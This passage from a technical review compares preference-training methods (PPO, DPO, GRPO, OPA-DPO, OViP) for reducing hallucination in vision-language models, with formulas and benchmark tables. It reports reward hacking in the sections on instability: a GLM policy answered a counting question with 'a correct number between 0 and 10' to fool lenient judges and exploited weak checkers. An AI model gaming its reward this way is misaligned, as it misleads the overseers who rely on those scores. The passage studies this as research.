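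The diagnosis still rests on very few runs. Amirloo and colleagues give one set of settings per algorithm, so the comparison assumes they used the same ones with both reward models. They do not report repeated runs. A POVID run with larger batches or a lower learning rate might not have collapsed. A bad reward model may also do more harm when updates are noisy.

### What batch size does in text models

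The best evidence on batch size comes from work on text. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), Xu, Fu and colleagues began with PPO at a batch size of 64 and added three techniques one after another.

Advantage normalization subtracts the batch average from every advantage and divides by the standard deviation, so the scale of the rewards does not determine the size of the update. Larger batches reduce random error. The last technique updates the reference model with a moving average of the policy's weights, so that it slowly follows the policy. The KL penalty then limits how fast the policy moves but holds it less tightly to its starting point.

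The dialogue score in the table comes from a reward model that was not used in training. APPS and CodeContest are programming tests, and their figures are the percentage of problems solved within 5 attempts for APPS and 1,000 for CodeContest.

| Training | Dialogue score | APPS, introductory | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| PPO, batch size 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
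| With advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| And larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| And a moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

On the programming tests, the reward was almost perfect because it came from running the code, yet plain PPO made the model much worse. Poor settings can therefore ruin training even when the reward is accurate. On dialogue, where the reward came from a model trained on human preferences, plain PPO gained 0.174 over the supervised model, and the three techniques together added only 0.012 more.

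Describing an image is more like dialogue than like competitive programming, because most answers are partly good and the reward comes from a learned model. The three techniques would therefore probably have made a modest difference to Apple's stable PPO run. But the dialogue model had 7 billion parameters and the programming model 34 billion, so the type of task may not fully explain the contrast. LLaVA-RLHF already used large batches and normalized its advantages, but kept its reference model fixed.

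None of the three techniques fixes a reward model that scores the wrong answers higher. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how to train a good one. They found PPO somewhat better than DPO on dialogue. GPT-4 rated PPO's answers better in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with ties in the rest. Apple found no such advantage with images, and the quality of the reward model is a plausible reason.

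### A higher reward and a worse model

Apple's runs also provide some evidence about the KL penalty. Amirloo and colleagues report in a footnote that the models with the highest reward during training did not do best on the benchmarks. Runs with a stronger penalty (a higher β), which stayed closer to the reference model and earned less reward, did better. The paper does not list results for each value of β, so the best setting is uncertain, but the pattern is consistent with a reward model that is reliable only near the answers it was trained on.

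For RLOO, they settled on β = 0.4 after rescaling the rewards to have a standard deviation of 1. With these settings, if one answer's reward is a standard deviation higher than another's, the optimal policy makes the ratio of their probabilities about 12 times what it was under the reference model. A lower β would give a flawed reward more influence. LLaVA-RLHF's β of 0.1 is not directly comparable, because its rewards were on a different scale.

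By contrast, many recent projects on mathematical and scientific reasoning switch off the KL penalty altogether, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on two vision-language models trained to reason at length, lists removing the penalty as one of its improvements. Most of the rewards for those models came from checking a final answer against a known one. When the reward is that reliable, keeping the policy near its starting point mostly slows training. The moving reference model in the programming experiments worked for a similar reason.

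Detailed image descriptions have no single correct answer to check, and work on captioning still uses the KL penalty. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) rewards captions partly for their similarity to human-written ones. It gives METEOR, one of its metrics, a small weight because METEOR can favor short captions. Its per-token KL penalty gives the policy feedback before the caption is complete, but this feedback measures only distance from the original model and cannot identify which object was hallucinated.

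### Three problems called instability

When researchers call PPO unstable, they may mean that the model's answers degenerate, that the reward rises while the quality of the answers falls, or that training works only with carefully tuned settings. These problems can occur together, but they have different remedies.

The policy collapsed into degenerate answers in Apple's POVID runs. Amirloo and colleagues do not describe these answers, so readers can't tell whether the policy repeated itself, stopped early or wrote nonsense. Later reports confirm that vision-language models can collapse in this way, and that a bad reward model is not the only possible cause.

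*GTR* (2025) trained agents based on LLaVA-1.6 to play a card game and do simulated household tasks. The agents' written reasoning degenerated in both the 7B and 13B models, and extending training from 15,000 to 30,000 steps did not help. *GTR* attributes this to a reward that depended only on the agent's final action, and its remedy was to guide the reasoning as well.

The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a related failure in a model that takes text, images and audio. Early in training, the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, rose or fell sharply. According to the report, this happened because the policy overfit easy questions and because the software that generates answers computed slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. PPO and its relatives divide one probability by another, so these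 differences can distort the updates.

*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolated the second cause, the mismatch between training and inference, by building a training system for text models without it. The paper found that the mismatch is by itself a significant trigger of collapse. Neither Apple's study nor LLaVA-RLHF tested for it. The mismatch is unlikely to be the main reason PPO collapsed in Apple's study, because the stable VLFeedback runs presumably used the same software.

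Offline training can fail just as badly. In Xu and colleagues' programming experiments, a 34B model trained with DPO on stored pairs of correct and incorrect programs wrote meaningless code that solved none of the problems.

**Rising reward with falling quality** has the most support in multimodal work. In LLaVA-RLHF, plain PPO produced longer answers that were no more accurate. The runs in Apple's footnote are another example. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), by contrast, the policy learned to leave facts out when a single score covered the whole caption. Without a reference to compare against, it became considerably worse at tasks such as identifying objects, counting them and reading text. With rewards for individual claims, the captions stayed longer and missed fewer facts.

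The GLM report describes a model that, after more than 500 training steps, answered a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10", which some language-model judges accepted. In another run, the program checking science and mathematics answers was sound, but those checking other image questions were weak. The policy learned to exploit the weak checkers, and after about step 150 its scores on science and mathematics also fell sharply. Because all the tasks train the same weights, a flawed reward on one task can hurt performance on tasks with sound rewards. In this run, exploiting a reward led to a general collapse, and the same may have happened with POVID.

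The GLM team's main remedy was a separate, carefully tested checker for each type of task. Min and colleagues, whose reward model marks hallucinated phrases instead of scoring whole answers, argue that their method largely avoids the problem. The hallucination rate their reward model detected fell and then leveled off, whereas they would expect it to keep falling if the policy were learning to exploit the reward model. This is weak evidence because they measured the rate with the same reward model. A policy could also stop improving after learning a few phrases that the reward model misses.

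PPO's **sensitivity to settings** is well documented for text, where advantage normalization alone more than doubled its result on the APPS test. The multimodal evidence is much thinner. Sun and colleagues published one working configuration. Apple's team describes a much narrower search over settings for PPO and RLOO than for DPO, so the DPO baseline may have been better tuned. The GLM report recommends large batches when training on many kinds of task. It also recommends generating extra answers to keep the number of useful prompts steady from step to step, since in GRPO a prompt provides no training signal if its answers are all right or all wrong.

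PPO's reputation for instability has nevertheless influenced later work on hallucination. In their 2025 study of filtered pairs, Yu and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning methods are often unstable in training, and they chose iterative DPO without running PPO. The collapses in Apple's study are better evidence against training a reward model on POVID than against PPO. Repeating the POVID runs with 17,000 ranked VLFeedback pairs would show whether the collapses came from the number of pairs or from the way they were made.

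## Whether DPO can learn answers the model would not write: OPA-DPO and its successors

A person or a stronger model can correct a mistake that appears in every answer the policy writes, but the policy might almost never write the corrected answer itself. Yang and colleagues, who also retested LLaVA-RLHF, argue that DPO cannot learn such answers, so their method, OPA-DPO (on-policy alignment DPO), fine-tunes the model on the corrections before DPO begins. OPA-DPO cut LLaVA-1.5 7B's hallucination rate on AMBER from 34.7% to 11.6%, although the theory behind it is overstated.

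### The KL term and the vanishing gradient

The first half of the argument concerns the KL penalty, which averages log(π/π_ref) over the policy's answers. If the policy gives an answer a fixed, nonzero probability while the reference model's probability for it approaches zero, both the logarithm and the penalty grow without limit. Yang and colleagues conclude that a policy trained on this objective can "never" learn the answer.

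The second half concerns the gradient of the DPO loss. For one pair it is

$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,w\,\Big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\Big),$$

$$w=\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big),\qquad \hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The weight *w* starts at one half, and the first update makes the preferred answer more likely. If that answer's probability started near zero, a tiny increase can multiply it many times over. Its implied reward then becomes large and *w* falls toward zero. According to Yang and colleagues, learning from the pair stops while the answer is still too unlikely for the model to write.

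They say that only DPO has this problem, because PPO samples its answers from the current policy. But PPO cannot learn from an answer it never samples. An answer with a probability of one in a million would probably not have appeared in the roughly 256,000 rollouts of LLaVA-RLHF's training run. DPO can at least train on such an answer if it is supplied as a written correction.

### How rare is too rare

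"Never" would be correct if the reference probability were exactly zero, but a language model gives every token some probability. For an answer that is merely rare, the formula for the optimal policy shows how large a reward it needs. Suppose the reference model gives the corrected answer a probability of one in a million, and all other answers have the same, lower reward. The corrected answer reaches even odds when

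$$e^{\Delta r/\beta}\approx 10^6,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta r\approx 0.1\times\log 10^6\approx 1.4$$

with β = 0.1. On the Bradley–Terry scale, an advantage of 1.4 means that a judge prefers the corrected answer about 80% of the time. An answer a thousand times rarer needs an advantage of only 2.1. A larger β makes rare answers much harder to learn. At β = 0.5, the value RLHF-V used, the one-in-a-million answer needs an advantage of 6.9, or a 99.9% preference.

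The gradient weight doesn't have to vanish so early either. When the answer's probability has risen from one in a million to 50%, its implied reward is 0.1 × log 500,000, or 1.3. If the rejected answer's implied reward is still zero, *w* is 0.21, a little under half its initial value.

A better version of the argument depends on length. The implied reward sums log(π/π_ref) over every token, so many small changes can together shrink the pair's weight *w* to almost nothing. Suppose a preferred answer of 100 tokens shares little wording with the rejected one, and training multiplies the probability of each of its tokens by 1.5. The implied reward is then 0.1 × 100 × log 1.5, or about 4, and *w* has fallen below 0.02. A crucial word that started at 1% has reached only 1.5%. The model has learned the answer's general style, but the pair now has too little weight to teach the word. This should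 be less of a problem for a minimal correction, which keeps most of the rejected answer's wording, so most of the terms in the loss nearly cancel.

Length is also a problem for the definition of "on-policy". Yang and colleagues call an answer on-policy if its probability under the reference model exceeds a small threshold. But if each token of a 100-token answer has a probability of 50%, the probability of the whole answer is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A threshold high enough to exclude unlikely corrections would also exclude most of the model's own long answers.

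Yang and colleagues measure how likely the corrections are by their average log-probability per token, as does *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025). This removes most of the effect of length, but an average can still hide a very unlikely word. If 99 tokens each have a probability of 50% and the hundredth has one of 0.01%, the geometric mean is still 46%. For hallucination, the probability the model assigns to each corrected word in its context matters most.

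### Fine-tuning first, then DPO

OPA-DPO starts with 4,800 items from the RLAIF-V dataset. The model answers each prompt, and GPT-4V receives the image, the model's answer and, as an approximate guide, the dataset's preferred answer. GPT-4V then goes through the model's answer sentence by sentence, rating each for accuracy and changing as little as possible. In one description of a living room, for example, it replaced "potted plant" with a vase of flowers. GPT-4V's feedback can also contain hallucinations, and Yang and colleagues show an example.

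OPA-DPO then fine-tunes the model with LoRA for two passes over the corrected answers and the dataset's preferred answers. The fine-tuned model is both the starting point and the reference model for four passes of DPO, which pairs each of the two better answers with the model's original answer. The loss also includes image pairs and an anchor, both adapted from mDPO.

The ablation tests the two stages separately and together on AMBER:

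| Training | Hallucination rate, 7B | Coverage, 7B | Hallucination rate, 13B | Coverage, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 51.6% | 31.8% | 51.9% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 21.4% | 54.1% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 48.0% | 27.5% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6% | 47.9% | 12.8% | 48.3% |

The 7B results don't support the theory that DPO can learn little from the corrections until fine-tuning has made them likely. If that were true, DPO should have achieved much more after fine-tuning than without it, but it lowered the hallucination rate by 11.6 points after fine-tuning and 12.1 points on its own. The gains from fine-tuning and DPO therefore roughly add up. The 13B results fit the theory better, since DPO lowered the rate by 4.3 points on its own and 8.6 after fine-tuning. On Object HalBench, though, DPO lowered the 13B model's response-level hallucination rate by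 18 points on its own and 15 after fine-tuning.

Relative reductions support the theory better than absolute ones. On AMBER, DPO alone cut the 7B model's hallucination rate by 35%, while DPO after fine-tuning cut the remaining rate by 50%. Whether fine-tuning makes DPO more effective therefore depends on the benchmark and on whether reductions are measured in relative or absolute terms. The combination clearly works better than either stage alone in every case.

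DPO alone reduced hallucination, but it probably did not teach the model the corrections. Yang and colleagues took 200 answers that GPT-4V had revised heavily and measured the average log-probability of their tokens. This average hardly changed after DPO alone but rose considerably after fine-tuning and DPO. The simplest explanation for the reduction is that DPO alone made the original errors less likely.

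### Moving the reference model

The same 200 revised answers show where the model changed. At each token, Yang and colleagues calculated the KL divergence between two models' predictions for the next token, and then averaged the results:

| Change measured | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model to DPO only | 0.039 | 0.044 |
| Original model to fine-tuned model | 0.276 | 0.174 |
| Fine-tuned model to fine-tuning plus DPO | 0.025 | 0.036 |
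| Original model to fine-tuning plus DPO | 0.371 | 0.261 |

OPA-DPO gets around the KL constraint by fine-tuning the model first and using the result as DPO's reference model. Most of the movement away from the original model happened during fine-tuning, which has no KL penalty. DPO then penalized only further movement from the fine-tuned model. The finished 7B model was more than nine times as far from the original as the model trained with DPO alone.

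These figures don't prove that the KL term held DPO back. The peak learning rate for fine-tuning was 20 times that for DPO, though DPO took about eight times as many steps. A run of DPO alone with a higher learning rate would help show whether the KL term or the learning rate was responsible. The table also reports divergence along GPT-4V's revised answers, whereas the penalty in the objective averages over the policy's own answers.

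### What the lower rate cost

Fine-tuning slightly increased the 7B model's coverage, from 51.6% to 52.8%, but DPO lowered it to about 48%, with or without fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues describe the finished model as slightly conservative. In one of their examples, the original model describes three people in a field surrounded by trees, and the final model leaves out the trees. The 7B model's overall score on LLaVA-Bench barely changed, from 83.0 to 83.2, but that test is small. A later study, OViP, rescored OPA-DPO with a measure that also accounts for omitted content.

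The extra terms in the loss also reduced a more basic problem, in which the model gets stuck repeating a phrase or sentence. This happened in 15.7% of the 7B model's AMBER descriptions without the image pairs, 6.7% without the anchor, and 0.6% with both terms. Too much weight on the image pairs was also harmful. When Yang and colleagues raised that weight from 0.2 to 1, the AMBER hallucination rate fell to 9.3%, the lowest in their experiments, but coverage fell to 43.5%, one description in five ended in repetition, and the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench rose from 45% to 59%.

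The sentence weights in the DPO stage probably contributed little. They are based on GPT-4V's ratings, and their stated aim is to focus training on errors and their corrections. The published values do the reverse, giving 2.5 to sentences without errors and 1 to completely wrong ones. Removing these weights, together with a second set that emphasizes image-recognition errors, raised the 7B model's hallucination rate by only one point.

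### Pushing down the wrong word

The rejected answer matters as much as the preferred one, because the probabilities of all possible next words must sum to one. Suppose the model is describing the woman's blue umbrella and gives "red" 90%, "blue" 9% and "green" 1%. The model computes these probabilities from a score for each word, called a logit. A gradient step that makes "green" less likely raises the other logits in proportion to the words' current probabilities, so the logit for "red" rises by far the most. With a step size of 1, "red" rises to 95.6% and "blue", the correct word, falls to 4.3%, less than half its earlier probability, even though training penalized only "green".

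*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and finds that it is stronger when the rejected answer was already unlikely. *SPS* (2026) extends the reasoning from single tokens to whole answers, where probability concentrates on the answer the model already favored. In vision-language models, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* traces the effect to rejected answers that are too easy. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reviews a pattern that squeezing could contribute to, in which DPO makes the preferred answer less likely along with the rejected one. The anchor in OPA-DPO is meant to keep the preferred answer from becoming less likely.

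All this is an argument against injected errors like POVID's, which the model might never make. If the rejected answer contains the model's own mistake, the same step lowers "red" to 88.2% and raises "blue" to 10.7%. The corrections in RLHF-V and OPA-DPO have this advantage, at least when developers collect them for the model they are training, because the rejected answer then comes from that model.

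### A proof that proves less

Yu and colleagues (not the RLHF-V team) argue more broadly in their 2025 study of filtered pairs that if a hallucinated word is the model's most likely choice, it remains so after off-policy training.

Their proof considers one gradient step of ordinary imitation toward one target word, with only the model's final layer changing. Let *p_h* be the probability of the most likely hallucinated word and *p_c* that of a correct word other than the target. They claim that the gap *p_h* − *p_c* never shrinks, so the correct word never overtakes the hallucinated one.

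The condition "other than the target" excludes the target word itself, which is the case of most interest. If the target is "blue", the claim might cover "navy" but not "blue". In the umbrella example, two steps of size 1 toward "blue" are enough to make it more likely than "red". The calculation also has no rejected answer, so it does not describe DPO. It does not depend on who wrote the target word, so it would apply equally to on-policy training.

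The inequality is also backwards. The proof shows that the hallucinated word's probability changes less favorably than the other word's, which shrinks the gap between them, but its last line concludes that the gap grows. In the example, one step toward "blue" narrows the gap between "red" and "green" from 89 points to 59. A weaker result still holds. If the steps are small enough, the two words stay in the same order, so training on one correct word will not by itself make a different correct word more likely than the hallucinated one.

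### Choosing a clean answer from the model's own

The same paper's experiments are better evidence than its proof. Yu and colleagues wanted preferred answers that the model had written itself but that contained no hallucinations. RLAIF-V's error counts do not guarantee that an answer is free of hallucinations.

The classifier used to find such answers is an adapted Qwen2-VL-7B, trained on 8,400 answers that LLaVA-1.5 7B gave to POVID's questions. DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, labeled these answers by comparing them with the dataset's reference answers and a list of objects in the image. When judging new answers, the classifier is also given the image and a reference answer. For each prompt, the preferred answer is the clean one with the lowest estimated probability of hallucination, and the rejected answer is the hallucinated one with the highest.

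The method is called iterative, but only its second round is on-policy. The first round uses the datasets' reference answers as the preferred answers and the model's hallucinated answers as the rejected ones. In the second round, the classifier selects both the preferred and rejected answers from the updated model's samples. To test whether on-policy preferred answers help, Yu and colleagues repeated the second round with the reference answers as the preferred ones. The results are for LLaVA-1.5 7B.

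| Training | Object HalBench response rate | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| First round only | 48.7% | 50% |
| Second round, reference answers preferred | 24.3% | 48% |
| Second round, model's clean answers preferred | 13.7% | 34% |
| Same, with weighted pairs | 12.3% | 30% |

With the prompts, rejected answers and loss held constant, the model's own clean answers worked considerably better than the off-policy reference answers. The reference answers still halved the hallucination rate on Object HalBench, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that off-policy training leaves the dominant hallucinations in place. They had almost no effect on MMHal-Bench. The reference answers may also differ from the model's in length, style or accuracy, so the gap doesn't measure only the effect of how probable the answers were under the model. The ablation does not report coverage.

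The weights in the last row give a pair full weight when the policy's implied rewards for its two responses are equal, and the weight falls toward one half as those rewards move apart in either direction. The extra gain is about four of the 300 descriptions in Object HalBench and four of the 96 answers in MMHal-Bench, so it could be due to chance.

Yu and colleagues report that, on AMBER, their 7B model had a higher hallucination rate than OPA-DPO's (13.6% against 11.4%) but also higher coverage (48.6% against 45.5%). At 13B, the two methods were nearly equal on both measures. Importing corrections through fine-tuning and selecting the model's own clean answers can evidently lead to similar results.

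### Giving the model a hint

A compromise is to give the model the missing information but have it write the preferred answer itself. *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)* (Zhao and Li, 2025) does this with hints. After the model answers, GPT-4V compares its answer with a reference answer and writes a short hint about the main mistake. The model then answers again with the hint in its prompt. DPO uses the second answer as the preferred one and the first as the rejected one, with the hint removed from the prompt.

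Training with RPO on 4,000 RLAIF-V items lowered LLaVA-1.5 7B's hallucination rate on AMBER to 10.5%, with coverage at 49.5%. When Zhao and Li instead used the reference answers as the preferred ones, the hallucination rate was 16.1% and coverage 44.3%. Asking for a second answer without a hint resulted in a rate of 14.5% and coverage of 46.4%. With hints from Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, the hallucination rate was 11.0%, nearly as low as with hints from GPT-4V. At 13B, RPO lowered the hallucination rate to 11.9% and raised coverage slightly, from 51.9% to 53.3%, whereas OPA-DPO had lowered coverage.

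Zhao and Li call these pairs strictly on-policy, but that is true only while the hint is present. If the hint mentions a blue umbrella, the model will readily write "blue", but without the hint that word may be as unlikely as before. The second answer still keeps the model's own style and phrasing. The success of training on such answers suggests that an unlikely word in a familiar sentence is easier to learn than a whole answer in someone else's style, as expected from the arithmetic about length.

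In the run with reference answers, DPO still cut the original hallucination rate by more than half. This is further evidence against the claim that DPO can never learn answers the model would not write. However, the loss included other terms, one of which trains the model to predict the same words without the hint as with it.

### P²-DPO: changing the image instead

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P²-DPO*, repeat the argument about off-policy answers and add an error. They say that as the reference probability of a preferred answer approaches zero, its implied reward goes to infinity, so the gradient vanishes. Zhao and Li say that the log-ratio behind the implied reward becomes very negative. Neither happens at the start of training, because the policy and the reference model are identical, so the ratio is 1 and the implied reward is zero, however rare the answer is.

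P²-DPO introduces a way to make preference pairs without a human or stronger model to judge the answers. The first kind of pair addresses details that the model looks at but misreads. A program finds the relevant region of the image using the model's attention, a measure of which parts of the image influence its answer. The model writes the preferred answer with an additional close-up of that region, and the rejected answer with the region partly erased. The second kind addresses sensitivity to image quality. The model writes the rejected answer from a noisy image. It writes the preferred answer from the clean image, using a decoding method that favors words whose scores drop when the image is noisy.

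Zhang and colleagues compared this with ordinary DPO on RLHF-V's human corrections. The table gives hallucination rates on AMBER:

| Model | Before training | DPO on RLHF-V | P²-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 36.4% | 34.5% | 26.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 39.1% | 39.5% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 29.0% | 29.3% | 24.9% |

P²-DPO helped the LLaVA model most and barely helped the 3B Qwen model. The comparison omits AMBER's coverage metric and OPA-DPO, which reached a far lower hallucination rate on the same LLaVA model. The paper gives two different figures for its method on LLaVA-1.5, 26.7% in the main results and 29.3% in the ablation.

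Two further tests check whether the pairs improve the use of visual information. For questions about text in photographs, Zhang and colleagues selected cases where LLaVA-1.5 already focused its attention on the right place. Accuracy on these was 66.3% for the original model, 65.7% after DPO on RLHF-V and 70.1% after P²-DPO. On POPE with moderately noisy images, P²-DPO raised F1 by more than four points over the original model. Both gains are in skills the pairs were designed to teach.

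Zhang and colleagues also try to measure how off-policy the pairs are by scoring how strongly the base model already favors the preferred answer. RLHF-V's pairs averaged −58.5, and P²-DPO's two kinds averaged 12.4 and 45.6. The team takes the negative score as a sign that RLHF-V's pairs are hard to learn from. But it had filtered its own pairs using a similar margin, which probably raised their averages. A positive score also means that the model already ranks the pair correctly, so the model may learn less from it.

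The ablation gives little support to the idea that on-policy data is enough. LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate was 34.7% with only the noise-based pairs and 33.6% with only the attention-based pairs. Both are close to the 34.5% from DPO on RLHF-V's corrections, even though LLaVA-1.5 had written every answer in the noise-based and attention-based pairs. Combining the two kinds of pair brought the rate to 33.1%, and the clear improvement came only when Zhang and colleagues also added a loss that ties the preferred answer to the enhanced image.

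## Online DPO, iterative DPO and GRPO on the same prompts: OViP

Apple's study compared online with offline DPO but did not test an iterative method, and its reinforcement learning runs relied on separately trained reward models. *OViP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO, mDPO, iterative DPO, GRPO and its own online method, also called OViP, on the same prompts. All the models started from LLaVA-1.5. The data were 8,730 examples covering 4,013 image-question pairs, taken from OPA-DPO, in which Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on corrections before DPO.

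On the 7B model, the offline DPO methods removed more false objects from descriptions, while the online methods kept more of the true ones. Which result is better depends on how much an omission should count relative to a false object.

### How GRPO uses a group of answers

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) comes from 2024 work on mathematical reasoning in text models. The policy writes *k* answers to the same prompt and a scorer gives each one a reward. An answer's advantage is its distance from the group's mean, measured in standard deviations:

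$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}.$$

The four park descriptions from the RLOO example had rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. Their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is 1.87, so their advantages under GRPO are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. Like RLOO, GRPO applies an answer's advantage to all of its tokens, but it updates the policy with PPO's clipped rule. The group mean replaces PPO's value model. In its original form, GRPO adds the KL penalty to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

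Dividing by the standard deviation makes small differences in score count as much as large ones, even though a one-point difference from a noisy judge may mean nothing. If a judge gives four answers scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6, the last answer gets an advantage of +1.73, which is more than the best park description got, although that description scored twice its group's average.

### OViP's loop

OViP also samples a group of answers, 16 per prompt, but trains only on pairs with a clear difference in quality. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small text-only language model, scores each answer from 0 to 10 by comparing it with the dataset's reference answer, without access to the image. It is instructed not to rate an answer as very good if it is much more detailed than the reference, presumably because it cannot check the extra details.

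Two answers form a pair if the preferred one scores above 5, the rejected one scores below 5, and

$$r_w-r_l>\max(3,\;2\sigma_r),$$

where σ_r is the standard deviation of the 16 scores. The filter has much the same purpose as the one Yu and colleagues used in 2025, which kept only prompts with both a clean and a hallucinated answer.

Under the 2σ condition, a prompt that the model gets right exactly half the time produces no pair of its own answers, although it would seem ideal for teaching the difference between good and bad answers. If eight answers score 7 and eight score 3, σ is 2, and the gap of 4 points does not exceed 2σ. If instead 15 answers score 7 and one scores 3, σ is about 1, and the bad answer can be paired with a good one.

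In that case OViP falls back on pairing the worst answer with the reference. Liu and colleagues describe this fallback as a remedy for prompts on which all the answers are poor, but their pseudocode applies it whenever no pair qualifies and the worst answer scores below 5. Some of OViP's preferred answers are therefore off-policy, and the paper does not report how many.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* that offline supervision from stronger models teaches a weaker model to guess, because it includes details the weaker model cannot perceive. OViP avoids this problem when the preferred answer is the model's own, but the fallback can reintroduce it.

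For each pair, OViP also creates an image that matches the wrong answer. Suppose a photograph shows a sandwich with tomato and lettuce, and the model's answer mentions egg and tomato. Qwen writes a short description of a sandwich with egg and tomato, and the image generator FLUX.1-dev draws it. However, the instructions in the appendix request an image that fits the "correct answer" and differs from the "inaccurate response", so the method works as described only if the program puts the model's wrong answer in the "correct answer" slot.

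The training loss is the DPO loss on the two answers plus a loss on the two images. Let *s*(*m*) be log(π/π_ref) for the preferred answer given image *m*, and *s*(∅) the same quantity with no image. With *m′* as the generated image, the second loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{image}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta_1\big(s(m)-s(\varnothing)\big)+\beta_2\big(s(\varnothing)-s(m')\big)\Big).$$

Liu and colleagues set both β₁ and β₂ to 0.1. Because the values are equal, the two *s*(∅) terms cancel, which leaves mDPO's image loss with a generated image in place of the random crop.

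### False objects and missing objects

The table gives the main results for the 7B model. An epoch is one pass over the training data. CHAIR, an AMBER metric, is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image. GPT-4o replaced the text-only judge for MMHal-Bench.

| Training | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench response rate | MMHal-Bench score | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
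| None | 7.1% | 50.0% | 51.4% | 1.90 | 57.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.5% | 50.6% | 20.6% | 2.52 | 52.2 |
| DPO | 3.7% | 48.9% | 26.6% | 2.35 | 56.7 |
| mDPO | 3.4% | 48.6% | 25.5% | 2.55 | 55.8 |
| Iterative DPO | 3.9% | 48.7% | 27.1% | 2.32 | 56.4 |
| GRPO, two epochs | 4.8% | 51.2% | 35.0% | 2.45 | 58.7 |
| OViP | 4.0% | 51.1% | 33.2% | 2.52 | 63.1 |
| OViP, two epochs | 4.0% | 51.6% | 29.5% | 2.65 | 60.9 |

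DPO cut the share of false objects by nearly half but lost about one point of coverage, while GRPO cut the share by a third and gained about one point of coverage. OViP came close to DPO on false objects and to GRPO on coverage. Iterative DPO, whose second epoch used newly sampled answers, did no better than ordinary DPO, so resampling once did not bring the benefits of online training.

However, some offline methods raised coverage. Supervised fine-tuning raised it slightly and left fewer false objects on AMBER than OViP did, though it did worst on LLaVA-Bench. HALVA, an offline method that creates rejected answers by inserting errors into correct ones, raised coverage to 52.9%, the highest of any 7B model in the comparison. But it removed the fewest false objects, lowering CHAIR only to 5.7%.

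The scoring may explain part of the online methods' advantage in coverage. OViP's scorer compares each answer with a reference, so an answer that omits something in the reference is likely to score lower. RLAIF-V counts only rejected claims, so it doesn't penalize omissions. If GRPO used the same scorer as OViP, which seems likely, both online methods were directly rewarded for completeness. The offline DPO run used ready-made pairs, so it differed from the online runs in its labels as well as in when the answers were sampled.

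With the 13B model, the trade-off mostly disappeared. DPO lowered CHAIR from 6.5% to 3.6% and lost only 0.4 points of coverage. Two epochs of OViP also reached 3.6% and raised coverage by 2.7 points, to 53.7%. GRPO was slightly worse than OViP on both, with 3.8% CHAIR and 52.4% coverage.

### Counting omissions

Liu and colleagues argue that omission is a form of hallucination, at least in image captioning, because leaving an object out of a caption effectively treats it as absent. This stretches the meaning of "hallucination", since a reader who learns that three people are standing in a field does not conclude that there are no trees. But a model that is asked for a detailed description and leaves out the main contents of the image has not done what was asked.

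Their remedy is an F1 score that combines the share of mentioned objects that are really present, *P* = 1 − CHAIR, with coverage, *R*:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The OViP paper computed a similar score for Object HalBench. It also tested the published 7B models from OPA-DPO, RLAIF-V and HALVA, each trained on its own data.

| Model | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER coverage | AMBER F1 | Object HalBench response rate | Object HalBench F1 |
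|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.1% | 50.0% | 65.0 | 51.4% | 72.4 |
| OPA-DPO | 2.4% | 45.2% | 61.8 | 6.4% | 63.3 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.1% | 49.8% | 65.8 | 9.4% | 69.8 |
| HALVA | 5.7% | 52.9% | 67.8 | 43.4% | 76.0 |
| DPO | 3.7% | 48.9% | 64.9 | 26.6% | 72.0 |
| GRPO, two epochs | 4.8% | 51.2% | 66.6 | 35.0% | 73.8 |
| OViP | 4.0% | 51.1% | 66.7 | 33.2% | 73.5 |

The rescoring reverses the order. OPA-DPO has the fewest false objects on both benchmarks but the lowest F1, below that of the untrained model. In one example, its description of a photograph omits a man. RLAIF-V loses less because its coverage on AMBER is almost unchanged, but its F1 on Object HalBench also falls below the untrained model's.

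F1 penalizes missing objects more than false ones here, because *P* is above 90%, *R* is near 50%, and F1 responds more to whichever is lower. For the untrained model, one point of coverage changes F1 about 3.5 times as much as one point of CHAIR. This is why DPO gets a slightly lower F1 than the untrained model despite removing nearly half of the false objects. Someone who thinks a false object is worse than a missing one would still prefer DPO, and could reasonably prefer OPA-DPO.

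### An index with OViP as the yardstick

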